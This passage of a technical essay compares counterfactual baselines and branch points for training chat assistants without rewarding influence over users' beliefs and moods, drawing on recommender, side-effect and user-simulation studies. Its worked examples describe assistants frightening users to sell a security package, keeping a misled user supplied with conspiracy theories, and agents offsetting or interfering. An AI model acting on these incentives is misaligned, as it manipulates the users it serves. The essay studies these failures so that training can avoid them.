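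*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the reader believed wrote it. In the study, 334 students answered personal questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Either a person or a language model had written the partner's answers, and the experimenters told some students the truth about which it was and misled the others.

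Students who believed their partner was human wrote replies about 9% longer and felt closer to the partner (4.17 against 3.72 on a nine-point scale). Their replies didn't differ significantly in disclosure, which the experimenters measured by counting words about the self, emotions and other people. The belief alone can therefore change what a user types. The partner's answers also affected closeness, since students who thought they were talking to a person felt closer to their partner if they read the model's answers rather than human ones. But the partners' answers were written in advance, so the experiment didn't measure how these differences build up when each side responds to the other.

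People may hold back from a machine in medical conversations too. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation and gave every group the same script. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by computer and 3.85 with a chatbot. This goes against the common idea that people confide more in a machine because it can't judge them. The doctor-by-computer and chatbot averages didn't differ significantly, but that comparison is weak because many people in the doctor-by-computer group also thought they had chatted with a machine.

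Other aspects of a conversation may depend less on who people think they are talking to. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites experiments in which people chose similar topics whether they were talking to a person, a robot or a voice assistant. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these dialogues reduce belief in conspiracies even when people think the AI is a human.

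For a chat assistant, $Z(\text{human}, \text{AI})$ seems the better baseline. Real users know they are using a chatbot, whatever it writes. If the imagined user thinks a person is answering, the assistant learns to write for someone who may be warmer and more talkative than its real users. If the real and imagined users both believe they are talking to a chatbot, they differ only because of the messages they receive.

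This choice weakens the argument from accepted influence, which concerned people who knew they were dealing with a person and could judge that person's motives. The developer would have to argue that the helper's words are acceptable even when users don't know this. That is plausible for a pharmacist's explanation of antibiotics, but less so for a friend's sympathy, which may mean little to someone who thinks a machine produced it.

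### Transcripts and imitation

Most existing transcripts of human help have the wrong label for this purpose, because the people being helped knew that a human was answering. For many uses of chatbots, few transcripts of human help exist. Hardly anyone asks a person to rewrite the same email ten times, and conversations with doctors or crisis lines are usually confidential. Even for the narrow task of persuading residents to evacuate, Zhang and colleagues had only a few hundred dialogues. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

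A developer could pay people to hold new conversations. The policy conversations in those experiments lasted about 14 minutes, so helpers' pay for 100,000 conversations of that length would be about £700,000 at the debaters' basic rate of £30 an hour, or about £3.3 million at the canvassers' rate. A large AI company could afford this, but it would also have to find users for the conversations and helpers who knew about subjects as varied as tax and dental pain.

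Training a model to imitate human helpers would be cheaper, but the baseline would then be a fixed model again, with whatever faults it had learned from its training data. Giving a model human examples also doesn't guarantee that it will get the results humans get. When people played the residents in the evacuation study, a language model that could look up human operators' past messages persuaded 68% of them, while the same model without those messages persuaded 74%. The model might also imitate the wrong people, for example if half of its home-security transcripts came from alarm sellers.

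## The user's state at an earlier turn as the baseline

The developer can use the user's actual state at an earlier turn as the baseline, scoring every later turn as if the user still had the beliefs, preferences and mood they had then. The earlier turn could be turn 0, before the assistant has written anything, or the turn just before the message being scored. Either way, the developer needs to record or estimate only one state, whereas baselines that use a silent assistant, a frozen model or a human helper require working out how an imagined conversation would have gone.

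Farquhar and colleagues describe this fixed-state baseline as a heuristic for cases where the designer can record the initial state and expects it to change relatively little. They point out that it amounts to the same thing as an older proposal, in which the designer learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it, and uses it to reward the agent.

Suppose everyone in the home-security example arrives calm, so $p$ = 0. Basic advice then scores 0.7 as the second message, and the package scores 0.3. The best pair is a plain opening followed by basic advice, which scores 1.20 in training. It scores 1.17 with real users and does not frighten them.

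The turn-0 state also meets both conditions for a baseline, because nothing the assistant writes can affect a state that came before it. The rule lets the user change freely and leaves the change out of the score, whereas a starting-state penalty punishes an agent for moving the world away from how it began.

### When an old state is close enough

The approximation is safest in short chats. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) compares the length of its 2,155 conversations with those in two older collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In both older collections, more than 60% of conversations consisted of one user message and one reply, so they had no later turn for the baseline to affect. The median conversation in *ThoughtTrace* had eight messages, including the assistant's. Participants had ten minutes for each task, and few people's politics or taste in music will change in that time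 unless something influences them.

The approximation is poor when the user is supposed to change. After an hour of teaching, a maths tutor's messages would still be scored as if the student knew only what they knew at the start. The problem is milder in planning. Someone who asks for "a holiday somewhere warm" may find out what they want only by seeing options, but each option would still be scored against their vague first request.

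A fixed state also leaves out changes that the assistant had nothing to do with. Suppose a user is planning a picnic and sees a forecast of rain halfway through the chat. With any of the baselines described earlier, the imagined user could have seen the forecast too, so the assistant would learn to suggest somewhere indoors. With the turn-0 state, the imagined user still expects sunshine, so indoor suggestions score badly.

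For a user in crisis, a fixed earlier state is a better baseline than silence, because it keeps their distress at the level they arrived with, whereas being ignored might have made it worse. But the assistant still learns to write its fifth message as if the user felt as bad as they did when it wrote its first.

A developer who knows roughly how people change could use a rule instead of a constant, predicting the next delicate state from the present one. Farquhar and colleagues call this a "state baseline". In chat, the rule might be that worry fades by a fifth with each turn. This still needs no imagined conversation, but someone has to supply the rule, and nobody seems to have measured one for chat.

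### Three baselines in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues compared a fixed state with two alternatives in their recommender simulation, which had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A group of small neural networks learned to choose articles that users would click on. Users who clicked became more active, and the simulation assumed that all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. Networks got more clicks when their users had developed predictable tastes, so this selection created the incentive to change users.

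The experimenters changed only the score used for selection. The fixed-state version counted the clicks a network would have received if users still had their original preferences. The policy version used the preferences that users would have developed under a random recommender. The state-rule version assumed that each user's preference for their favorite type of article grew slightly stronger at every step.

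Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the policy version slowed the drift in preferences only slightly more than the other two. None of the three meaningfully reduced recommendation accuracy, and each increased training time by less than 15%.

The fixed state did nearly as well as a method that has to simulate another recommender, which is encouraging. But the simulation's conditions favored it. Users' preferences changed slowly, at a tenth of the rate set for their loyalty to the service, and only the recommendations could change them. A fixed state doesn't account for the effects of outside events, and the simulation had none. In chat, outside events could change users' preferences, so this result is only weak evidence that a fixed state would work well there.

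Users' preferences still drifted somewhat under every method, as they did with random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues explain that preferences move faster when users see the same topic more often, which happens when a recommender predicts their tastes accurately. In this simulation, a good recommender narrows people's interests even if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

### Users who arrive misled, and the would-be poet

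*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes the main case against scoring by a person's initial preferences. Its "initial reward" objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the person's state at the start. In words, the person as they first were judges everything that happens later.

This baseline works well for Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, if he arrives as a sceptic. If he arrives already believing the theories, the system keeps supplying them because he rates every exposure highly. In the paper's model, Bob would return to his sceptical state if the system did nothing, so the system is keeping him misled. Even if he changed his mind by chance, the objective would favor converting him back, because it would still judge outcomes by the views he arrived with.

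The paper calls this *lock-in*, meaning that a system unnaturally keeps a person in one state. In its example closest to chat, Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that learned his preferences on the first day, then optimized for them, might encourage those patterns even if he would soon have begun to question them.

The same objective can push a person away from their initial state. As with the natural-shifts objective, the system scores highest by persuading Derek, the would-be poet, to take up a life he will dislike. It then keeps urging him to continue, although he loses 10 points at every step by his new preferences. These losses don't affect the score, because it is still based on the preferences Derek had when he was ambitious and had not tried that life. The paper notes that such losses can be arbitrarily large.

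Another example in the paper complicates the conclusion that initial preferences should simply count for less. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but she would be glad of them once she had started. Her case has the same mathematical structure as that of Bob the sceptic, so an objective that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also keeps the trainer from nudging Diana. A developer who wants different results for the two cases has to judge which change is good.

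These examples don't all transfer directly to path-specific objectives, because the initial-reward objective uses the person's old state only to score what happens, while their behavior still follows from their real, changing state. The initial-reward objective can therefore reward a system for preventing change, as the paper shows with a cooking game. A human cook who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups could come to like handling onions after doing it once. The cook would then deliver fewer soups, which is a loss under the original preferences, so a robot helper learns to block the cook's way to the onions.

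A path-specific objective would also calculate the cook's later *behavior* from the original preferences. An onion would then change nothing, so the robot would have no reason to interfere. The same distinction matters in chat. Suppose a user asks for help with a resignation letter and then starts to hesitate. If the developer scores the conversation by the user's first wish but lets the assistant read the real, hesitant replies, the assistant can gain by talking the user out of second thoughts. To remove that incentive, the developer must also generate the replies from the user's earlier state.

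This repair doesn't help Bob or Derek. The system gives Bob more conspiracy theories because the fixed Bob likes them, and it gains nothing from the effect on his beliefs. The lock-in is a side effect, and a path-specific objective leaves side effects in place.

### The most recent turn instead of the first

A developer could instead update the baseline at every turn. When the assistant writes message $t$, the objective holds the user at their current state for that message and everything after it. At the next turn, the calculation restarts from the user's new state. An appendix to the same paper works out what a system would do under this rule. The table compares the results with those for a baseline fixed at the user's first state.

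| Person on arrival | Judged by their first state | Judged by their most recent state |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, already misled | Always shows him conspiracy theories | Shows them for as long as he believes them |
| Derek, longing to be a poet | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there | Pushes him into poetry, but stops once he is unhappy |
| Diana, tired | Never nudges her | Nudges her only if something else has energized her |

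The update helps Derek somewhat. He still goes through the bad decision, since his ambitious self is the judge at that point, but the system no longer holds him to it. If his ambition returned, the system would encourage him again. Bob gains less. The system would respect a change of mind that came from elsewhere, but in the model the system's own messages prevent that change, so he stays misled. The paper makes a similar point about periodically retraining a reward model, because a person who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

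The most recent state works well for the user who sees a forecast of rain. That state includes the forecast, so the indoor suggestions are scored correctly from that turn on.

Using the user's most recent state as the baseline also means that training conversations can include worried users, so the assistant learns to answer them as they are. If the developer runs all of training in the frozen world, where $p$ = 0, there are no worried users in training, although one real user in ten is worried after a plain opening. Suppose the user's reply now shows whether they are worried. The best policy gives basic advice to calm users and offers the package to worried ones, for a real score of 0.50 + (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 1.22. Training in the frozen world gives the assistant no examples from which to learn to offer worried users the package, so what it writes to them is left to chance.

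Farquhar and colleagues show this kind of flexibility in a small game. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point and the short path, once clear, earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as fixed takes the long path. When the experimenters made the second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and then it took the short path.

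They consider this desirable in many cases because the agent responds to the world as it is. It is more worrying in chat, where an assistant that frightens a user by accident may then sell them the package, and the objective treats the fright as part of the situation. If several messages each add a little worry, each new baseline includes the worry added so far.

The developer also has to score the opening in a separate calculation that treats the user as calm through both turns. Suppose they instead score the second home-security message using the user's state just before it, and then credit the opening with the total. After an alarming opening, the chance of worry is 0.8 and the package scores 0.78, so the total is 0.45 + 0.78 = 1.23. This is the same score as in ordinary training, so the assistant again has an incentive to frighten the user.

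### How quickly users' goals change

The faster users change during a chat, the more the choice of turn matters. Most of the recent evidence is about changes in their goals. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may *reveal* that they are vegan, *revise* the location to Brooklyn, or *switch* to booking a table. Revealing something doesn't change the underlying goal, so a turn-0 baseline can account for it if the developer's record of the user is complete. After a revision or a switch, a turn-0 baseline reflects a goal the user no longer has.

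Using an outdated goal as the training baseline could reinforce a weakness that models already have. Tack and colleagues turned single questions into simulated conversations with six changes of goal, and GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. An older model, GPT 5.1, could state the user's current goal 98% of the time after two revelations but only 82% after two switches. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent can fail the task by obeying a withdrawn request, behavior that a turn-0 baseline might reward.

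Simulated users can't show how often real people change their goals. In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, about 76% of the messages after the first request extended or deepened the earlier task, and 17% were completely new requests. In WildChat, new requests made up about 55% of follow-ups, according to figures in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). Much of this gap may come from definitions, since the WildChat count treats a second translation on the same theme as a new request. *OnePred* (2026) reports that over 40% of the steps between users' messages were leaps, such as a move to a different but connected topic.

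Some of these changes are responses to the assistant's work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built models of individual users from such sessions, recording what each user wanted and what led them to ask for it or give up on it. In 23 of 58 tasks, the user had at least one goal that came up only in a particular situation, such as when a test failed.

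Kim and colleagues' method suggests a better way to define the fixed state, which is to include the user's conditional wishes. "If a test fails, I will want to know why" can be true of a user from the start, even though the request comes at turn 6. A developer who fixes these wishes, and lets events determine which become active, can hold the user constant without ignoring new requests. Leaving the wishes out could change which assistant looks best. When Kim and colleagues ranked five models as coding agents, GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks without conditional wishes and fourth on tasks with them, although each group was small and the tasks may have differed in other ways. One limitation of the method is that the simulated user asks only for things the real user asked for, even if a different agent would have given the user new ideas.

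All these studies track what people ask for. Someone who moves from debugging to a question about Python has a new goal, but their values and their trust in the assistant may be the same as before. No one seems to have published measurements of how fast values and trust change from turn to turn in ordinary chat. Frequent changes of goal are therefore a reason to leave goals out of the fixed state, but only weak evidence about whether the rest of it is safe to fix.

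Recording even one state accurately can be difficult. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) had computer science students choose an intention, such as generating or debugging code, before each chat with GPT-4, then checked 135 conversations by hand. Only 38.5% matched the stated intention throughout, and those that departed from it typically did so at the second prompt. In about a quarter of the conversations, even the first prompt didn't match, so a baseline built on those students' stated intentions would have been wrong before the assistant replied.

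The first message can mislead as well. Jin and colleagues asked people to privately write down their thoughts as they chatted, and found that leading models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. One user's opening message looked like a routine question about preparing for a trip, but the private note showed that the user was anxious and had little experience of travelling abroad. A developer who estimated the turn-0 state from that message alone would have recorded a calm user, and would have trained the assistant to write every later message for a calm user.

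## Where the imagined conversation branches off and how far it drifts

A developer who uses a silent assistant, a frozen model or a human helper as the baseline policy still has to choose a *branch point*, the turn at which the counterfactual conversation departs from the real one. The developer can branch once, before the assistant's first message, so that the imagined user talks to the baseline policy for the whole chat. The alternative is to branch again at every turn, so that the imagined user has read everything the real assistant wrote so far and talks to the baseline policy only from that point on.

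For the assistant's first message the two options are identical. By turn 10 they can describe very different people.

### Branch points in research on side effects

Researchers who want agents to avoid needless damage face a similar choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that lose points for changing their surroundings. At each step the agent receives

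$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared three baseline states in small grid games:

- the *starting state*, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- *inaction*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the beginning;
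- *stepwise inaction*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only.

Inaction corresponds to a single branch at the start, and stepwise inaction to a fresh branch at every turn.

In the sushi game, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. When the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The agent interfered under two of their three measures of distance. The third gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so it didn't affect behaviour. With either of the inaction baselines, the person eats the sushi in the imagined world too, so the agent leaves it alone.

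In the vase game, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. Stepwise inaction prevents this because it penalizes each change only once.

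Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, nothing has broken by the next step. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline world also has a vase on the belt, so the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by letting both worlds run on with an inactive agent and comparing how they develop.

They also warn that doing nothing can be a bad default. A car on a winding road crashes whenever the driver stops steering. An agent driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

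### Which of these problems carry over to chat

Interference and offsetting arise because the penalty gives the agent a reason to move the world towards the baseline. Suppose an assistant is penalized when the user's beliefs differ from what they would have been if it had said nothing. It could explain that antibiotics don't cure colds, earn points for accuracy, and then reduce its penalty by making the user doubt the explanation until they returned to their earlier belief.

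A path-specific objective has no such penalty, so the assistant gains nothing by undoing its explanation or by arguing a user out of an opinion they picked up from the news.

The counterfactual conversation has to continue for as many turns as the score covers, because a message can affect the user after a delay. Suppose the assistant mentions at turn 3 how easily a burglar can force a certain kind of window, and the user starts to worry only at turn 6, when it gets dark. If the developer holds the user's state at its baseline value for turn 4 and then goes back to the real state, the worry at turn 6 counts towards the score of the message at turn 3, which restores the control incentive.

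The warning about bad defaults also applies to chat. Suppose a user is following an assistant's instructions for shutting off a burst pipe, and the developer uses silence as the baseline and starts a new branch at every turn. At each turn, the imagined user has just lost their helper while water is running across the floor. The assistant then learns to write for someone in a panic, even if its clear instructions have kept the real user calm. If the baseline were a frozen model or a human helper instead, the instructions would continue, which is equivalent to following the road.

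### A single branch at the start

A single early branch removes the control incentive, and the developer needs only one counterfactual conversation per chat.

The failure comes later in the conversation. Suppose a user wants help choosing between two flats. Over nine turns, the assistant goes through both leases, and the user learns that flat A forbids pets and chooses flat B. The baseline policy, a frozen model, would have talked about commuting times, and the imagined user would have chosen flat A.

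If the developer treats preferences as delicate, training scores turn 10 as if the user wanted flat A. The real user needs a draft email to the landlord of flat B, but that reply scores badly, so the assistant learns to serve an imagined user who never had the last nine exchanges.

### A fresh branch at every turn

Farquhar and colleagues define their objective separately for each action. Their version of a policy baseline starts from the current state of the world, including the current delicate state, and projects how that state would develop if the baseline policy took over now. At turn 10, the imagined flat-hunter has read both leases and wants flat B, so the email to flat B's landlord scores well.

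The drawback is the same as when the developer uses the user's most recent state, because the objective takes past influence, including accidental manipulation, as given. Scores from the ice-cream game quantify this trade-off. To measure what the designers really wanted, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected score, which the agents never received, by deducting 11 points for pushing the person into the river.

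| Agent | Average score | Score with a penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The difference of about 0.5 between the two scores in the last row implies that the partly random agent pushed the person in about one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent which still took the long path after such an accident would do worse even on the corrected score, because it would be penalized for the accident and also miss the 10 points.

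The same trade-off appears in the home-security example. Suppose the assistant sends the alarming opening by accident, which can happen because a language model's output is partly random. Now 80% of users are worried. With a single early branch and a baseline policy that opens plainly, the assistant has learned to follow with basic advice, which these users would rate 0.46 on average. With a fresh branch, it has learned to offer the security package, which suits these users better as they now are and which they would rate 0.78 on average.

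The ice-cream game has no action for pulling the person out of the river. In a chat, the assistant could do the equivalent by telling the frightened user that break-ins are rare in their area. But a path-specific objective doesn't reward calming the user, so the assistant has a reason to adapt to the user's fear but not to reduce it.

Small accidents can also add up over a conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on. In one common pattern it worsened gradually, and in another it worsened and then recovered. Changing the chatbot's behaviour at an early point of escalation reduced the problem.

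The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and some of the chatbots are now old, so these results don't show how often ordinary chats go wrong. But when a conversation does deteriorate gradually and the imagined conversation branches off at turn 8, the user's starting point already includes seven turns of deterioration, which branching at turn 1 would avoid.

Fresh branches also need more computation. A single branch in a chat of $n$ turns takes $n$ imagined exchanges with the baseline policy. Fresh branches take $n$ exchanges for the first message, $n-1$ for the second and so on, or $n(n+1)/2$ in total. That is 55 exchanges for ten turns and 210 for twenty. The developer can reduce this by scoring each message on the next few turns only, but then the assistant gets no reward for any benefit that comes later.

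Branching is straightforward with simulated users. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes software that, before every user turn, saves a snapshot of the conversation so far and the state of the agent, its tools and the simulator. It can reload any snapshot and continue with a different user message. It could presumably also continue with a different assistant.

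### Context swapping

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed an older method, *context swapping*, in 2020. It looks like an easier way to get a counterfactual user. Several copies of a recommender each serve a separate group of users and exchange groups at every step. If a copy changes its users' tastes, the benefit goes to whichever copy serves them next.

Farquhar and colleagues regard context swapping as a restricted policy baseline and make two criticisms. First, the pool of groups is fixed, so each copy eventually returns to users it has influenced before, and swapping therefore weakens the control incentive without removing it. Second, the groups develop separately after the start, and the method never resets them to match the situation a copy faces at its next decision. They say this is why context swapping works poorly over many steps.

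In a chat version, three copies of an assistant might rotate among three users. A copy that frightens a user at turn 1 meets the same user again at turn 4 and can sell them the package then. If it waits until turn 8 to draft the email about flat B, the user it meets may have spent seven turns discussing something else.

In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, context swapping at first seemed to work, because the constant swaps slowed the recommender's learning and users' preferences drifted less. Over a longer run, the variety of users made the recommender more accurate, which in that simulation increases the drift.

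### How quickly two conversations separate

How much an early branch matters depends on how fast the imagined conversation moves away from the real one. As a simple invented model, suppose that if the two conversations have matched so far, the user's next replies are equivalent with probability $q$, and that conversations never rejoin after separating. The share of conversation pairs that still match after $n$ turns is then $q^n$.

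| Chance of a match at each turn | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.85 | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

With $q$ = 0.85, more than half of the imagined users have diverged from the real conversation by turn 5. Starting a new branch at each assistant message helps the later messages most. When the assistant writes its tenth message, the imagined user shares all nine earlier exchanges, and 85% of the next replies would match. Measuring the opening message's effects at turn 10 still relies on an imagined conversation that has been drifting since the start.

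No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly a person's side of a chat diverges after one assistant message is changed. A person can't have the same conversation twice, and the single-turn replacement experiments described earlier kept the user's messages fixed. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest human evidence. It took recorded conversations in which one person questioned another about a text, and replaced the human answers with a model's. In the 100 conversations checked, 23% of the questions no longer made sense. Some used "he" or "it" for a person or thing that was no longer mentioned, and others assumed facts missing from the new answers.

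These conversations had about seven questions each. At that length, the drift model with $q$ = 0.85 predicts that about 35% of questions would fail to match, while $q$ of about 0.91 would give the observed 23%. But a question can make sense without being the one the person would have asked, so 0.91 is probably too high for equivalent replies. The systems were also much weaker than current assistants.

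*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences affect results. It tested models in conversations with a simulated user who reacted to what the model wrote. In cases where one model had passed a scenario and another had failed it, each model was run again with the user messages from the other's conversation. Of the models that had failed, 45.8% now passed, and 54.2% of those that had passed now failed. When a model received user messages from its own earlier run, only 3.6% of the results changed. User replies depend on the assistant messages they answer, so a developer can't treat the replies from one conversation as neutral material for another.

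Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language models debate policy questions for 20 rounds. With all randomness removed, repeating a run with the same wording gave the same transcript. But rewording the question without changing its meaning made the committees' preferences move apart over the rounds, and often changed the final decision.

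They also ran committees on commercial services, where runs that were supposed to be identical still differed. In one scenario, the distance between runs grew by about 2% per round when all five members were the same model, doubling every 31 rounds, and by about 10% per round when the members were different models, doubling every 7. Letting members see fewer of the earlier arguments slowed divergence in all four scenarios where they tried it. A chat assistant that rereads the whole transcript at every turn may therefore be more prone to drift than one with a short memory, though this is an inference from committees.

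A later experiment measured drift in wording separately from drift in outcomes. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, disturbed a model's internal state at points where two words were almost equally likely. In 15 cases where this changed the text, they followed the deliberation to the end of its 20 rounds. All 15 transcripts remained different from the original, but only four led to a change in a preference or decision, and three ended in a different final decision. The experimenters selected these cases, so the proportions aren't estimates for committees in general. They do suggest that a developer should measure drift in the user's state, because counting changed words would exaggerate it.

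The separation can also be sudden. *Chaos in reason* (2026) studies a single model working through a problem and reports that a small disturbance can stay hidden while two runs produce identical words, but that the runs diverge abruptly once one word differs. This fits a fixed chance of separation at each turn better than a steady drift.

The assumption that conversations never rejoin after they branch is probably too pessimistic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between copies of the same model. Each model's debates tended to end in a characteristic region of style and content, which was similar across repeated runs. *Drift No More?* (2025) compares a model with a reference model as both read the same growing conversation, and finds that the gap between them doesn't grow without limit. A user with a definite goal may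 also limit drift, since someone who needs a late-night pharmacy will probably ask for one eventually, whatever the assistant says first.

Ko and Geiping's results are less reassuring when the baseline policy is a different model from the assistant in training. In debates between different models, each moved towards its partner's characteristic region, and some moved much further than others. A simulated user built on an easily influenced model could therefore end up in different places after talking to the frozen model and after talking to the new assistant. Averaging over many conversations would not remove this difference, because it would be consistent.

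### The same chance events in both conversations

Some drift comes from the assistant's influence and some from luck, and the path-specific objective requires the developer to keep luck the same. In the formula $U_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon)$, the real and imagined worlds share the chance factors, $\epsilon$. If the real user has an anxious temperament, or hears a neighbour's alarm at turn 4, the imagined user must too.

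Suppose one home-security user in ten has an anxious temperament, which makes them worry after a plain opening and write their later messages in a hurried style. Everyone else stays calm. If the two conversations share their chance factors, the imagined users who worry are the ones who write hurriedly. The assistant then learns to offer hurried writers the package, which they rate 0.9, rather than basic advice, which they rate 0.4.

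If the developer instead draws the imagined worry separately, one user in ten gets it regardless of writing style. Basic advice then scores 0.67 for hurried writers and the package 0.36, so the assistant learns to give basic advice to the people who least want it. Both methods get the average level of worry right, but the second assigns it to the wrong people.

Reusing a simulator's *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, does not reliably share chance between two conversations. The snapshot software mentioned above restores the original seed whenever it branches. A seed fixes a list of random numbers, and a language model typically uses one for each *token*, the word or part of a word that it writes next. The same numbers give the same text while the two conversations are identical. Once one text is a word longer than the other, every later number applies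 to a different choice.

The same random number can produce a different word even at the same position. For example, a simulated user might be about to write "calm", "worried" or "fine", with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A common method lays these chances end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose range contains the random number, so 0.68 gives "worried". In the other conversation, the chances are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. "Worried" is now more likely relative to both alternatives, but 0.68 gives "fine".

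*Gumbel-max sampling* avoids this by giving every possible word its own random value. At each position the model writes the word

$$y = \arg\max_{v}\,(\ell_v + g_v),$$

where $\ell_v$ is the model's raw score for word $v$ and $g_v$ is a random value from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. Each word has the same chance as in ordinary sampling, but the random values can now be stored and used again with new scores. In the example, the simulated user would write "worried" both times. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this property *counterfactual stability*: a word chosen in the first text is chosen again if its odds against the alternatives have risen. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies the same random values to two different models, so a frozen baseline model and a new assistant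 could share their luck as well.

Sharing the random values doesn't stop the texts from drifting apart. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, worked out which random values could have produced a given sentence, then reused them in an altered version of the model. In tests on unrelated sentence openings from Wikipedia, with continuations of at most 25 tokens, small differences in word choice still quickly built up into differences in meaning. In one example, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. The random values are tied to positions in the text, so an extra word misaligns them, just as it does with a seed.

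The choice of Gumbel values is also an assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two causal models can agree about the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about what a particular text would have been under different conditions. A developer could therefore run unlimited trials with a user simulator without learning which way of sharing randomness between the real and imagined conversations is correct.

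For human users there are no stored random values, so the developer would have to infer them from what the person wrote. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) did this with students' writing to generate a better or worse version of each student's text. Reusing the inferred values raised the new version's similarity to the original from 0.32 to 0.39 for short summaries and from 0.22 to 0.48 for essays, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values were much more useful after the model had been trained on student writing, because an ordinary language model assigns low probability to students' mistakes. McNichols and colleagues caution that students plan and revise, while the model writes one token at a time, so the results show what the model would have written in the student's place.

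## Whether the counterfactual replies can be estimated

A program can always produce a reply for the imagined user, but it is harder to find evidence that the user would have written it. No experiment can provide this evidence for a particular person, but experiments can show how users in general respond to a baseline policy.

### One user cannot have both conversations

Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, explain the difficulty with a medical example. Nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it, so no trial can reveal how many of the treated patients who died would have survived without it. Similarly, a user who has read the alarming opening about home security can't also reply as someone who has read only the plain one. Sending the plain opening a week later doesn't help, because the user may remember the alarming one.

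A randomised trial gives each opening to a different group of users. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, constructed a pair of models that shows what such a trial leaves open. To put it in terms of chat, suppose that two thirds of users ask about alarms after opening A, and one third ask after opening B. Two very different populations fit these figures:

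- In one population, two thirds of users ask only after A, and the rest ask only after B.
- In the other, a third always ask, a third never ask, and a third ask only after A.

A user who read B and asked about alarms would have kept quiet after A in the first population, but would have asked anyway in the second. Recruiting more people doesn't help distinguish the two populations, because every possible experiment gives the same results for both.

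An estimate for one person therefore needs an extra assumption, even with data from a randomised trial, as *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) explains. One such assumption, rank preservation, is that the users most inclined to ask after one opening are also the most inclined to ask after the other, which would rule out the first population. This may be reasonable for some questions, but the trial can't test it.

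### The recanting witness

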